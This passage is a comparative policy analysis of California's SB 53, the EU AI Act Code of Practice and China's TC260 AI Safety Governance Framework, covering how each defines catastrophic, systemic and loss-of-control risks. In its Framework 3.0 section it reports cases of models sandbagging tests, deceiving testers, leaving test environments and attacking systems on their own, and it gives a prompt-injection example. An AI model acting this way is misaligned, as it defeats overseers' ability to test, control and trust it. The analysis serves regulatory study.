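If the model chooses which banks to rob while a separate, specialized program breaks in, the developer can argue that the other program did the damage. That argument would probably fail in tort law, because a cause still counts when it "operated in combination with other causes", according to a decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, the instruction on multiple causes. Choosing the targets is more than a trivial part of a robbery. The 2024 bill's wording was more exact, since it depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause harm. A model that only picks targets arguably adds nothing to a burglary program's ability to break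 in, so SB 53's simpler wording may cover more.

### What counts as property

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property". This is circular, but it should cover cryptocurrency, software and trade secrets as well as stolen funds.

Summaries of the law differ on which losses count toward the $1 billion threshold. Goodwin refers to property damage, while Carnegie Endowment (2025) refers to "economic damages", which would normally also include lost income. The difference could decide a case. Suppose a model acting alone attacks a container port and closes it for two weeks. The attack ruins $150 million of equipment, $250 million of food rots on the docks, and businesses and workers lose $2 billion in sales and wages. The economic damage is $2.4 billion, but the property damage is $400 million, which is below the threshold.

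The lower figure fits the statute's wording better, because next week's sales are not yet anyone's property. The drafting history is less clear. According to the California Assembly, the July draft counted damage to "rights in money or property", and a right to unpaid wages fits that phrase fairly well. Dropping "rights in money" looks like a deliberate narrowing. However, the committee's September analysis still used the old phrase to explain the bill, so the committee may not have thought anything had changed.

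In the table, only the answer on share prices comes from an express rule. The others are interpretations of the phrase "damage to, or loss of, property".

| Loss from one qualifying incident | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money, cryptocurrency or shares | Yes | The owner has lost property |
| Cost of repairing machines or rebuilding deleted files | Probably | The cost measures the damage |
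| Wages and sales lost in a shutdown | Probably not | Expected income is not yet property |
| Two weeks without machines that are locked but unharmed | Unclear | "Loss" could include temporary loss of use |
| A developer's lost revenue after it withdraws its own model | Probably not | Expected income again |
| A fall in a company's share price | No | The statute excludes lost equity value |
| A fall in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency | Unclear | The exclusion mentions only equity |

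The last row is difficult because the rule on equity can be read in two ways. A lawyer could argue that a fall in the value of other property counts as a loss, since lawmakers would not have needed to exclude shares if a fall in market value never counted. But the committee's description uses the word "clarifies" for the amendment's effect on equity, which suggests that lawmakers thought falls in share value were already excluded.

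### Whether the exclusions swallow the rule

Frontier models learn largely from published text, so a developer could trace much of its model's output to something public. If tracing each fact to a public source were enough, the exclusion for public information would remove most of the weapons pathway and leave little more than cases where the model discovers something new. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry, which adds to the suspicion about the exclusions.

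Defenders of the exclusions can reply that without them, developers would have to assess a chatbot for repeating facts found in an encyclopedia, or for being a minor part of someone else's program. The law doesn't directly cover ordinary software and search engines, because they aren't frontier models, but companies now build frontier models into both. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* treats the law's limited scope as a strength, though it warns that the quarterly summaries could become a bureaucratic formality. Requiring developers to assess the risks of textbook facts would make that more likely.

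The criticism is right about one pathway but overstated for the law as a whole. The exclusion for public information concerns what a model tells people, whereas autonomous crime and evasion of control are things a model does. A model that robs a bank using a published hacking technique has still committed a crime. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's models and that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The requirements of large-scale damage or actual injury are a more likely explanation for that gap than the exclusions. Newsom has since asked state agencies for recommendations on expanded incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

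For the weapons pathway, the scope of the exclusion depends largely on how judges read "substantially similar". SB 53 requires judges to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Both favor a narrow reading of the exclusion. Omitting a doubtful risk may keep the state from learning about a real danger, whereas assessing it only requires the developer to write a few more pages.

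## The EU's systemic risk: a broad legal definition and four named risks

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms than SB 53 and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It defines systemic risk in point 65 of *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

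The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for applying this definition and names four risks that every signatory must assess. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination, and civil society groups objected strongly when the drafters removed it from the mandatory list.

### What each part of the definition requires

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. At first, only the best model may be able to guide a beginner through a difficult piece of chemistry, but two years later a free model on a laptop may be able to do the same. On a literal reading, the danger would then no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though it had grown.

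The words "specific to" have two readings. On the narrow reading, a risk counts only if it comes from something only the most advanced models can do. On the wide reading, any large-scale risk from an advanced model counts, even if smaller models pose it too. Similarly, a road authority with a mandate for risks "specific to" the heaviest trucks would study whether bridges can bear them. On the narrow reading, though, it might leave out drunk driving, which is dangerous in any vehicle and more dangerous in a very heavy truck.

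The definition refers to the EU market because the AI Act regulates what companies may sell. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as a type of product safety legislation. The impact doesn't have to be commercial, since the definition also lists health, safety and rights. But an attack in Brazil that affected nobody in Europe might not qualify, whereas California's definition has no geographical limit on victims.

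A model's reach can also make its impact significant, so a model with a hundred million European users might meet this part of the definition before anyone identifies a particular harm. *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities when officials classify a model. Article 3, however, requires the risk to be specific to those capabilities in every case. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarizes a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who argues that using both "high-impact" and "significant impact" could cause confusion about where a risk must come from and how far it must extend.

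The value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use those products. If a model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same, so discrimination fits the value-chain part of the definition very well. Weapons fit it less well, because a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot doesn't need a chain of companies. Weapons are a better fit for "specific to high-impact capabilities", since only advanced models can give expert help with a weapon, while quite simple software can discriminate. Which harms count as systemic therefore depends a good deal on which part of the definition the reader emphasizes.

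Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a remote chance of an epidemic and a near-certainty of many smaller injuries can both be large risks. The article does not specify how large a risk has to be.

### What recital 110 adds

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risk: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals impose no duties of their own.

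The recital then turns to dangers that international bodies had already identified. Some of them are close to California's pathways:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that don't follow human intent
- lower barriers to CBRN weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- models that copy themselves or train other models

Other risks on the recital's list have no counterpart in SB 53, including bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. The recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This is the closest either text comes to a severity threshold, and it applies to only one item on the list. For bias, the recital refers to risks to "individuals, communities or societies", which implies that a systemic risk need not threaten a whole city.

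### From a definition to a procedure

The Code sets out its method in Appendix 1 of its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The appendix starts with five types of risk, which repeat the five areas of harm in Article 3. It gives examples that a developer must draw on when listing what its model might do. The examples include major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, and the concentration of power.

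Next come the characteristics that make a risk systemic. Three are essential, and they restate the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six more "contributing characteristics" strengthen the case. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it

- increases with the model's capabilities
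- increases with its reach
- could materialize faster than people can respond
- could set off other risks
- would be hard or impossible to reverse
- could result from the actions of very few people.

The appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities, or ways a model tends to behave, such as inventing facts or seeking power. The remaining thirteen concern the model's circumstances, such as how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. "Discriminatory bias" is one of the propensities, so the Code treats it as a possible source of systemic risk even though discrimination is not one of the four risks that developers must always assess.

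Suppose a new model can work out where a stranger lives from three vacation photographs, and its developer lists this as a privacy risk. If older models can't do it, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Any app built on the model could offer the same service, and once a stalker learns someone's address, that person can't make it secret again. The developer would struggle to argue that this risk isn't systemic. Now suppose the model sometimes repeats phone numbers from its training data, as much weaker models also do. The harm to each person may be similar, but the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it.

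This test does not apply to the four specified systemic risks. The Code already classifies them as systemic, so a signatory must analyze all four for every model.

| | Four specified risks | All other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the risk is systemic? | The Code's drafters | The developer |
| Test for inclusion | None | The three essential characteristics |
| How the developer decides what is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk |
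| Work that follows | Scenarios, model tests, an estimate of the risk and a decision | The same |

A developer has good reason to keep the right-hand column short, because each extra risk requires all the work in the last row. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the full text by one of the vice-chairs who drafted it, includes the testing rules. These describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and normally require independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own team.

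Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report describing how it looked for other systemic risks. Officials can therefore notice if the search was superficial, although the Code doesn't expressly require the developer to explain why it rejected each risk.

### The four definitions

The Code's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers "attacks or accidents". A model qualifies if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use. The entry extends to "related weapons or materials", so it could cover a model that helped an amateur make a toxic gas that then leaked by mistake. SB 53, by contrast, requires the model to help create or release a weapon. The Code also has no exclusion for public information. A developer could still argue that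 repeating a textbook doesn't "significantly" lower any barrier, which would have much the same effect as an exclusion in clear cases.

Loss of control means that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if no injury, damage or crime follows. The March 2025 draft referred to loss of control that "may result in large-scale safety or security threats", but the final definition omits this condition. The final definition lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models. California's law covers a model's evasion of control only if the evasion could also cause harm above the statute's threshold.

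Cyber offence covers models that enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. It includes both models that attack on their own and models that help a human hacker, a distinction that decides many cases in California. A model that helps thousands of amateurs send crude phishing emails may fall outside the definition, because the attacks are large-scale but arguably not sophisticated. But the definition also mentions "attack scaling", which favors counting models that make ordinary attacks much more numerous.

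Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that persuades one pensioner to hand over her savings is outside the definition. Of the four named risks, only this one has no close equivalent among California's pathways. According to the definition, these capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including through "exploitation based on protected characteristics", for example religion or disability. This wording is the closest the mandatory list comes to covering discrimination.

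### Tiers instead of a number

California's law uses numerical thresholds to determine which harms it covers. The Code has no such cutoff, but it requires developers to set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, justify those criteria, and proceed with a model only if its risks meet them.

The developer starts by estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a grid that sets likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Code gives an example of this last format with the letters X and Y instead of figures.

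For each of the four specified risks, the developer also defines tiers of danger based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. When the developer compares its model with the tiers, it must add a safety margin to allow for tests that understate what the model can do, improvements after testing, and users who get around the safeguards.

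For cyber offence, a developer might define three tiers. A model in the lowest tier can find known flaws in small programs. One in the middle tier can find new flaws in widely used software with an expert's guidance, and one in the highest can break into a well-defended company network by itself. A new model might test in the middle tier but complete nine of the ten steps that the highest tier requires. The developer would then have to consider whether better instructions or an extra tool would get the model through the tenth. If the risk is unacceptable once the safety margin is included, the developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

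Another developer could define its highest tier differently and release a similar model without these steps. Earlier drafts included attempts to limit such differences. The first draft included a question about whether a standard set of tiers was emerging, and the second called for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final text has no common scale. It also requires developers to base tiers on capabilities, whereas the second draft would have let them use expected harm alone, an approach closer to California's. Capabilities are easier to test than expected harm, but a common scale would have made it possible to compare what different companies consider acceptable risk.

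The finished Code does contain one indirect shared reference point. According to the rules in Zacherl's edition, a developer can avoid outside evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different scenarios for harm. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, provided that the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Companies can therefore use models they were already selling in mid-2025 as a baseline for acceptable risk.

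The Code gives developers more freedom than SB 53 does to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, but it restricts them more once a model reaches that level. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas a signatory to the Code that finds a risk unacceptable has promised not to proceed until it has reduced the risk.

### Incidents that developers must report

The lack of a casualty figure also affects incident reporting. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of several outcomes, the first of which is "the death of a person". The Code sets a reporting deadline for each outcome, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

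| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Harm to health includes mental health. The second row differs most from California's rules, because a signatory must report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt.

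Under the last row, a developer must report a breach of EU equality law within 15 days if its model's involvement led to the breach. This applies even if the developer had decided before release that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk and left it out of its testing.

### How six mandatory risks became four

The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on November 14. Independent experts selected by the EU's AI Office wrote it, working with hundreds of participants from companies, universities and civil society. Its six mandatory risks included the automated use of models for AI research, because faster development could lead to unpredictable new models. Its entry on manipulation was much broader than the final one, covering disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The drafters had not yet chosen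 criteria for a systemic risk and asked readers to suggest some.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on December 19, set out its own criteria for systemic risks. These combined the wording of Article 3 with practical points, such as whether major international frameworks recognized the risk and whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it. The draft moved automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which reduced the list to five risks. Discrimination stayed on the list, but only if it was illegal, large-scale and caused by the model's own tendencies rather than intentional misuse. One example was the use of a model in automated decisions that affect large numbers of people.

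The change that caused the dispute came in March 2025, when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy and child sexual abuse material. The final text of July 2025 kept the same four mandatory risks but made the other list somewhat stronger by requiring developers to draw on its examples when they compile their own lists.

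| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
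| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Privacy | Optional | Must be considered | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material | Open question | Must be considered | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Example to draw on |

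Some harms that were covered only as part of a broader risk were dropped from the mandatory list. For example, the third draft counted large-scale fraud as a form of harmful manipulation, but the final definition doesn't mention fraud.

### The drafters' reasons and their critics

The drafters gave two reasons in the third draft. First, they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and so adopted the narrow reading of Article 3. Second, they considered some of the removed risks serious but better covered by the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

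Critics objected to the balance of the list even when it included discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, complained that the first draft favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights for which there was already evidence (CDT, 2024). In its comments on the same draft, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, expected that work on some of the listed categories would leave better-evidenced risks short of resources (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*).

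After the third draft, Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticized the move from the compulsory to the optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the most detailed reply to the drafters, argues that the narrow reading adds a second requirement that lawmakers never intended. Under that reading, a model must be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and each risk must also come from whatever makes the model advanced. In CDT's view, lawmakers were concerned with scale as well as novelty, since a very widely used model can amplify an old problem.

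CDT also disputes the claim that discrimination doesn't come from advanced capabilities. It cites research on African American English, which found that larger models could become more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect even as they got better at understanding it. But smaller models can be prejudiced too, so the finding doesn't show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. In the final Code, increasing with capabilities is only a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, so the research helps CDT's case but doesn't meet the drafters' main test.

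The other laws, according to CDT, leave large gaps:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly bind the companies that build products, and a product can fall outside them even if the model inside it poses systemic risks.
- The GDPR can apply to AI models, but data protection authorities decide case by case whether a particular model contains personal data.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
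- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

Suppose a small company builds a tool for screening job applications on top of a frontier model. The AI Act requires the company to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its tool. CDT argues that this rule doesn't cover bias in the underlying model, because the company can't retrain the model. That is probably too pessimistic, since the company could test several models and choose the least biased one. But it would have little information, and the developer that could fix the bias at its source might never have looked for it.

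In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other civil society groups added that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties other laws place on other companies. This is a strong objection to the drafters' second reason, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and makes no exception for those that another law also covers. The drafters also applied that reason inconsistently. They kept manipulation on the mandatory list, even though their entry on it in the third draft relied on guidelines about manipulative techniques that the Act already prohibits.

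The first reason for the narrow reading is harder to dismiss, because "specific to" must exclude something, and the widest reading would exclude almost nothing. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs called this link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. CDT can point to recital 110, which names bias and discrimination, but a recital can't override an article. The narrow reading is therefore defensible, though it is hard to see why lawmakers would have listed discrimination as an example if they had shared that reading.

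While some critics of the third draft wanted a longer list of risks, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It welcomed other parts of the draft but warned that weaker transparency would hurt smaller organizations.

The final text contains small concessions on rights. The list of dangerous capabilities now includes any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and the list of propensities mentions disregard for those rights. Neither addition requires a developer to test for discrimination unless the developer first decides that the risk is systemic.

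### Guidance and reviews since July 2025

The AI Office could settle much of this argument, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the office's guidance. When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to say publicly that it would apply the systemic risk rules only to risks specific to the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists two sets of Commission guidelines from 2026. A May draft covers how to classify high-risk systems, and the July 20 guidelines cover transparency. Neither covers which risks are systemic. The guide still dates the Code to July 10, 2025.

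The number of companies under these rules may change sooner than the list of harms. The chairs and vice-chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it, under Article 51 as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

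The drafters also recommended reviewing the Code every two years, with faster updates in emergencies, which would put the first review in mid-2027. That review could make assessing the risk of discrimination mandatory again without any amendment to the AI Act, since the drafters removed the requirement by changing only the Code. Each company would then have to decide whether to sign the new version.

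## China's Framework: one list for weapons, loss of control and social order

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the standards committee TC260, lists risks, explains each one in a few lines and recommends countermeasures. It has no equivalent of California's fifty-person threshold or the EU's test for deciding whether a risk is systemic. Its list includes both news apps that show people only stories they already agree with and help with making nerve gas.

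TC260 has published a new version of the Framework every September since 2024, and the list has grown each time. Framework 1.0 had 26 entries, and Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty in 2.0. Framework 3.0 has 28 entries on technical flaws, agents, robots and cyberattacks alone.

### Framework 1.0: two classes and 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 13 inherent risks, which are flaws in the technology, and 13 application risks, which come from how people use it. The inherent risks include decisions that nobody can explain, biased results, invented facts, poisoned training data and leaks of personal information. They also include a threat to the AI industry itself. TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code's list of four named risks includes anything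 similar.

TC260 sorts the 13 application risks into four groups.

| Group | What the entries cover |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Harmful content, confusion about what is real, leaks of business secrets, cyberattacks, flaws that spread from one model to others built on it |
| Real world | Failures in areas such as finance, energy and transport; ordinary crime; misuse of dual-use technology |
| Cognitive | "Information cocoons" and cognitive warfare |
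| Ethical | Discrimination and unequal access to AI, challenges to the traditional social order, future loss of control |

The entry on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, is the closest to California's weapons pathway. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This describes uplift, although TC260 doesn't use the word. Unlike CBRN, the list leaves out radiological weapons and includes missiles. If a model helped an armed group improve the guidance system of a missile with a conventional warhead, the Chinese entry would apply but California's weapons pathway would not. The entry also covers software weapons that find and exploit security flaws automatically.

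An information cocoon is what English speakers usually call a filter bubble. A service learns what a user likes and keeps supplying more of it, so the user sees less of anything else. This can happen without any intent to deceive, whereas the EU's harmful manipulation requires a "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behavior. The entry on cognitive warfare is closer to the EU's concept and covers fake news and images, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' internal affairs and automated accounts that gain influence over public debate. The separate entry on harmful content lists threats to "ideological security", roughly the protection of the Communist Party's official ideas, which China's binding content rules also address.

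The entry on social order is the furthest from anything in California's law. TC260 is concerned that AI will change "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so make society less stable. If a generation of young people preferred chatbots to marriage and had fewer children, that would fit the entry even if nobody had been injured, deceived or robbed. A developer would probably struggle to test a model for this before release.

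Loss of control comes last on the list, after discrimination and social order. TC260 describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. In the copy of Framework 1.0 in the AGORA database, TC260 recommends two countermeasures for this group of risks: filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Neither would do much about a model that escaped from its developer's computers before anyone deployed it.

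Framework 1.0 devoted two or three of its 26 entries to frontier AI risks, so *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, was generous to credit it with "substantial treatment" of them. It did include specific measures against weapons, advising developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, and to trace what their systems are ultimately used for.

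TC260's advice on training data conflicts with SB 53's exclusion for public information. Developers take much of their training data from public sources, so the advice treats public knowledge as a problem once a model contains it. TC260's list has no exclusions, no minimum amount of harm, and no rule on how directly a model must have caused the harm.

### Framework 2.0: a class for effects on society

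TC260 released Framework 2.0 on September 15, 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", especially reasoning models and small, capable models that anyone can download. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual", because the second gives more than thirty recommendations for different stages of a system's life.

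The most visible change was a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects on society and the environment, some of which were new to the framework. Framework 1.0 had mentioned employment only in passing, as one of the traditional views that AI might change. In 2.0, as Jiang quotes it, TC260 warned that capital, technology and data were gaining importance at the expense of labor, "leading to a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". New risks included data centers' use of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on products that imitate human companionship. Sheehan and Singer also found a new concern that people who rely on AI tools could lose some of their ability to learn, do research and create independently.

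TC260 moved other parts of the class from the ethical risks of applications in 1.0. The warning about employment, childbirth and education is nearly unchanged, as is the list of things an uncontrollable AI might do. TC260 added that "leaps" in intelligence might come suddenly and exceed expectations, which makes the danger sound less remote, but it still placed loss of control in an undefined future. Geopolitechs says Framework 1.0 also had a derivative class, but the text of that version has only two classes.

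The weapons entry changed more substantially. Its new title refers to "loss of control" over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase means that the authorities lose control of dangerous knowledge, not that people lose control of an AI system. TC260 explained how this could happen in a passage that Jiang quotes. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also look up documents while answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could use the model's knowledge and the retrieved documents to learn how to design, manufacture and use a weapon, which would undermine existing arms controls.

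Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training. The one countermeasure they mention, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, was already in Framework 1.0. It also does little about retrieval. If a developer removes every paper on nerve agents from the training data but connects the model to a search engine, the model can still find those papers and explain them using its general knowledge of chemistry.

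Official attention to AI-related weapons risks has also been uneven outside the Framework. A later issue of *AI Safety in China* reports that China's arms control white paper raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but didn't address other ways AI could contribute to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. Sheehan and Singer find the response unsatisfying because TC260 only recommended stronger assessment of how flaws spread. This does not address criminals, who have no reason to assess the malicious models they build.

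The last important addition in Framework 2.0 was a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, to join the four in Framework 1.0. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with the same subject. It recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers provide "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would stop an AI system automatically, much as a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall too fast.

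The Carnegie Endowment traces this idea in Chinese policy to September 2021, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI, including one on ensuring that AI "is always under human control". The norms came from a single ministry and didn't necessarily reflect the views of the Party's leaders. By 2025, the principle also appeared in guidance issued under the country's most powerful internet regulator.

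### Framework 3.0: agents, robots and AI that improves itself

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. This shift explains most of the changes to the list. The law professor Wen Yuheng told China Daily that what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world.

The new heading for agents has four entries:

- An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or someone may steal its login details.
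- It may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may replace its goal with another.
- The tools and services it calls may be compromised.
- Its memory may be wrong, or an attacker may tamper with it or steal it.

For example, an agent asked to book a hotel might open a web page with hidden instructions to forward the user's emails. Under California's law, this would matter only if it formed part of a very large theft or attack. TC260 gives agents their own appendix, the longest of the three at nine pages.

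Embodied AI means AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot or a vehicle. TC260 lists perception errors, physical accidents, harm from close contact with people, and failures that spread through a group of machines. These categories would cover a surgical robot that misjudges the position of an artery, or a faulty warehouse robot that blocks a corridor and causes others to pile up behind it. SB 53 would not cover either malfunction, even if it hurt more than fifty people, unless it amounted to the model evading control.

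Version 1.0 had one main entry on cyberattacks, while the current version has a heading with three. One is the spread of attack skills, since attackers can now instruct AI in ordinary language. Another is that defenses based on fixed rules and known attack patterns may fail against AI that adapts. The third is that agents may attack on their own initiative, even without a malicious user. In TC260's scenario, an agent pursuing a legitimate goal breaks a rule to achieve it and attacks another system, which in serious cases could cause a widespread incident without warning.

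A related change is less visible because it is in the class of inherent risks. TC260's entry on "behavior that departs from expectations" covers models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 treated the acquisition of outside resources as part of a speculative ethical risk in 2024, but as a flaw in existing models in 2026. It supports the entry with a box of industry reports, including cases in which some models recognized a test and deliberately performed worse, and others left their test environments and broke into real systems.

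In its preface, TC260 observes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which can then make further improvements faster. TC260 is unsure whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control, but says the question calls for attention and vigilance. The EU Code covers much the same danger under loss of control, where it mentions AI that develops other AI. California's rules cover it only if it could lead to one of the kinds of harm they list.

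The opening principles of Framework 3.0 also mention AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but call only for research on shared norms for dealing with them. Although the phrase resembles SB 53's wording, the passage gives no definition, number or list of pathways. A nearby principle commits TC260 to timely measures against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The equivalent sentence in 2024 mentioned national security, the public interest and individual rights, but not human survival.

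TC260 now says open models are hard to keep safe because users can remove or weaken the safeguards and a developer can't send a repair to every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because their developers set the rules alone and outsiders have difficulty checking them. A television interviewer told Wen that 3.0 also names prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, according to a transcript reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The document is non-binding, so such a prohibition has force only if a regulator or another law adopts it.

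The table shows where each version places the main risks. "Probably" marks a placement inferred from TC260's class definitions and the other versions, not from the entry itself.

| Risk | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapons | Application | Application | Probably application |
| Cyberattacks | Application | Probably application | Application, with its own heading |
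| Agents | No heading | No heading | Application, with its own heading |
| Robots and other embodied AI | No heading | No heading | Application, with its own heading |
| Loss of control | Application, as an ethical risk | Derivative | Inherent for current behavior, derivative for escape from human control |
| Information cocoons and cognitive warfare | Application | Probably application | Probably application |
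| Discrimination | Inherent and application | Derivative and probably inherent | Inherent and probably derivative |
| Social order | Application, as an ethical risk | Derivative | Probably derivative |
| Jobs | Application, as part of social order | Derivative | Probably derivative |
| Electricity, land and water | Not listed | Derivative | Probably derivative |
| Emotional dependence | Not listed | Derivative | Application, under embodied AI |
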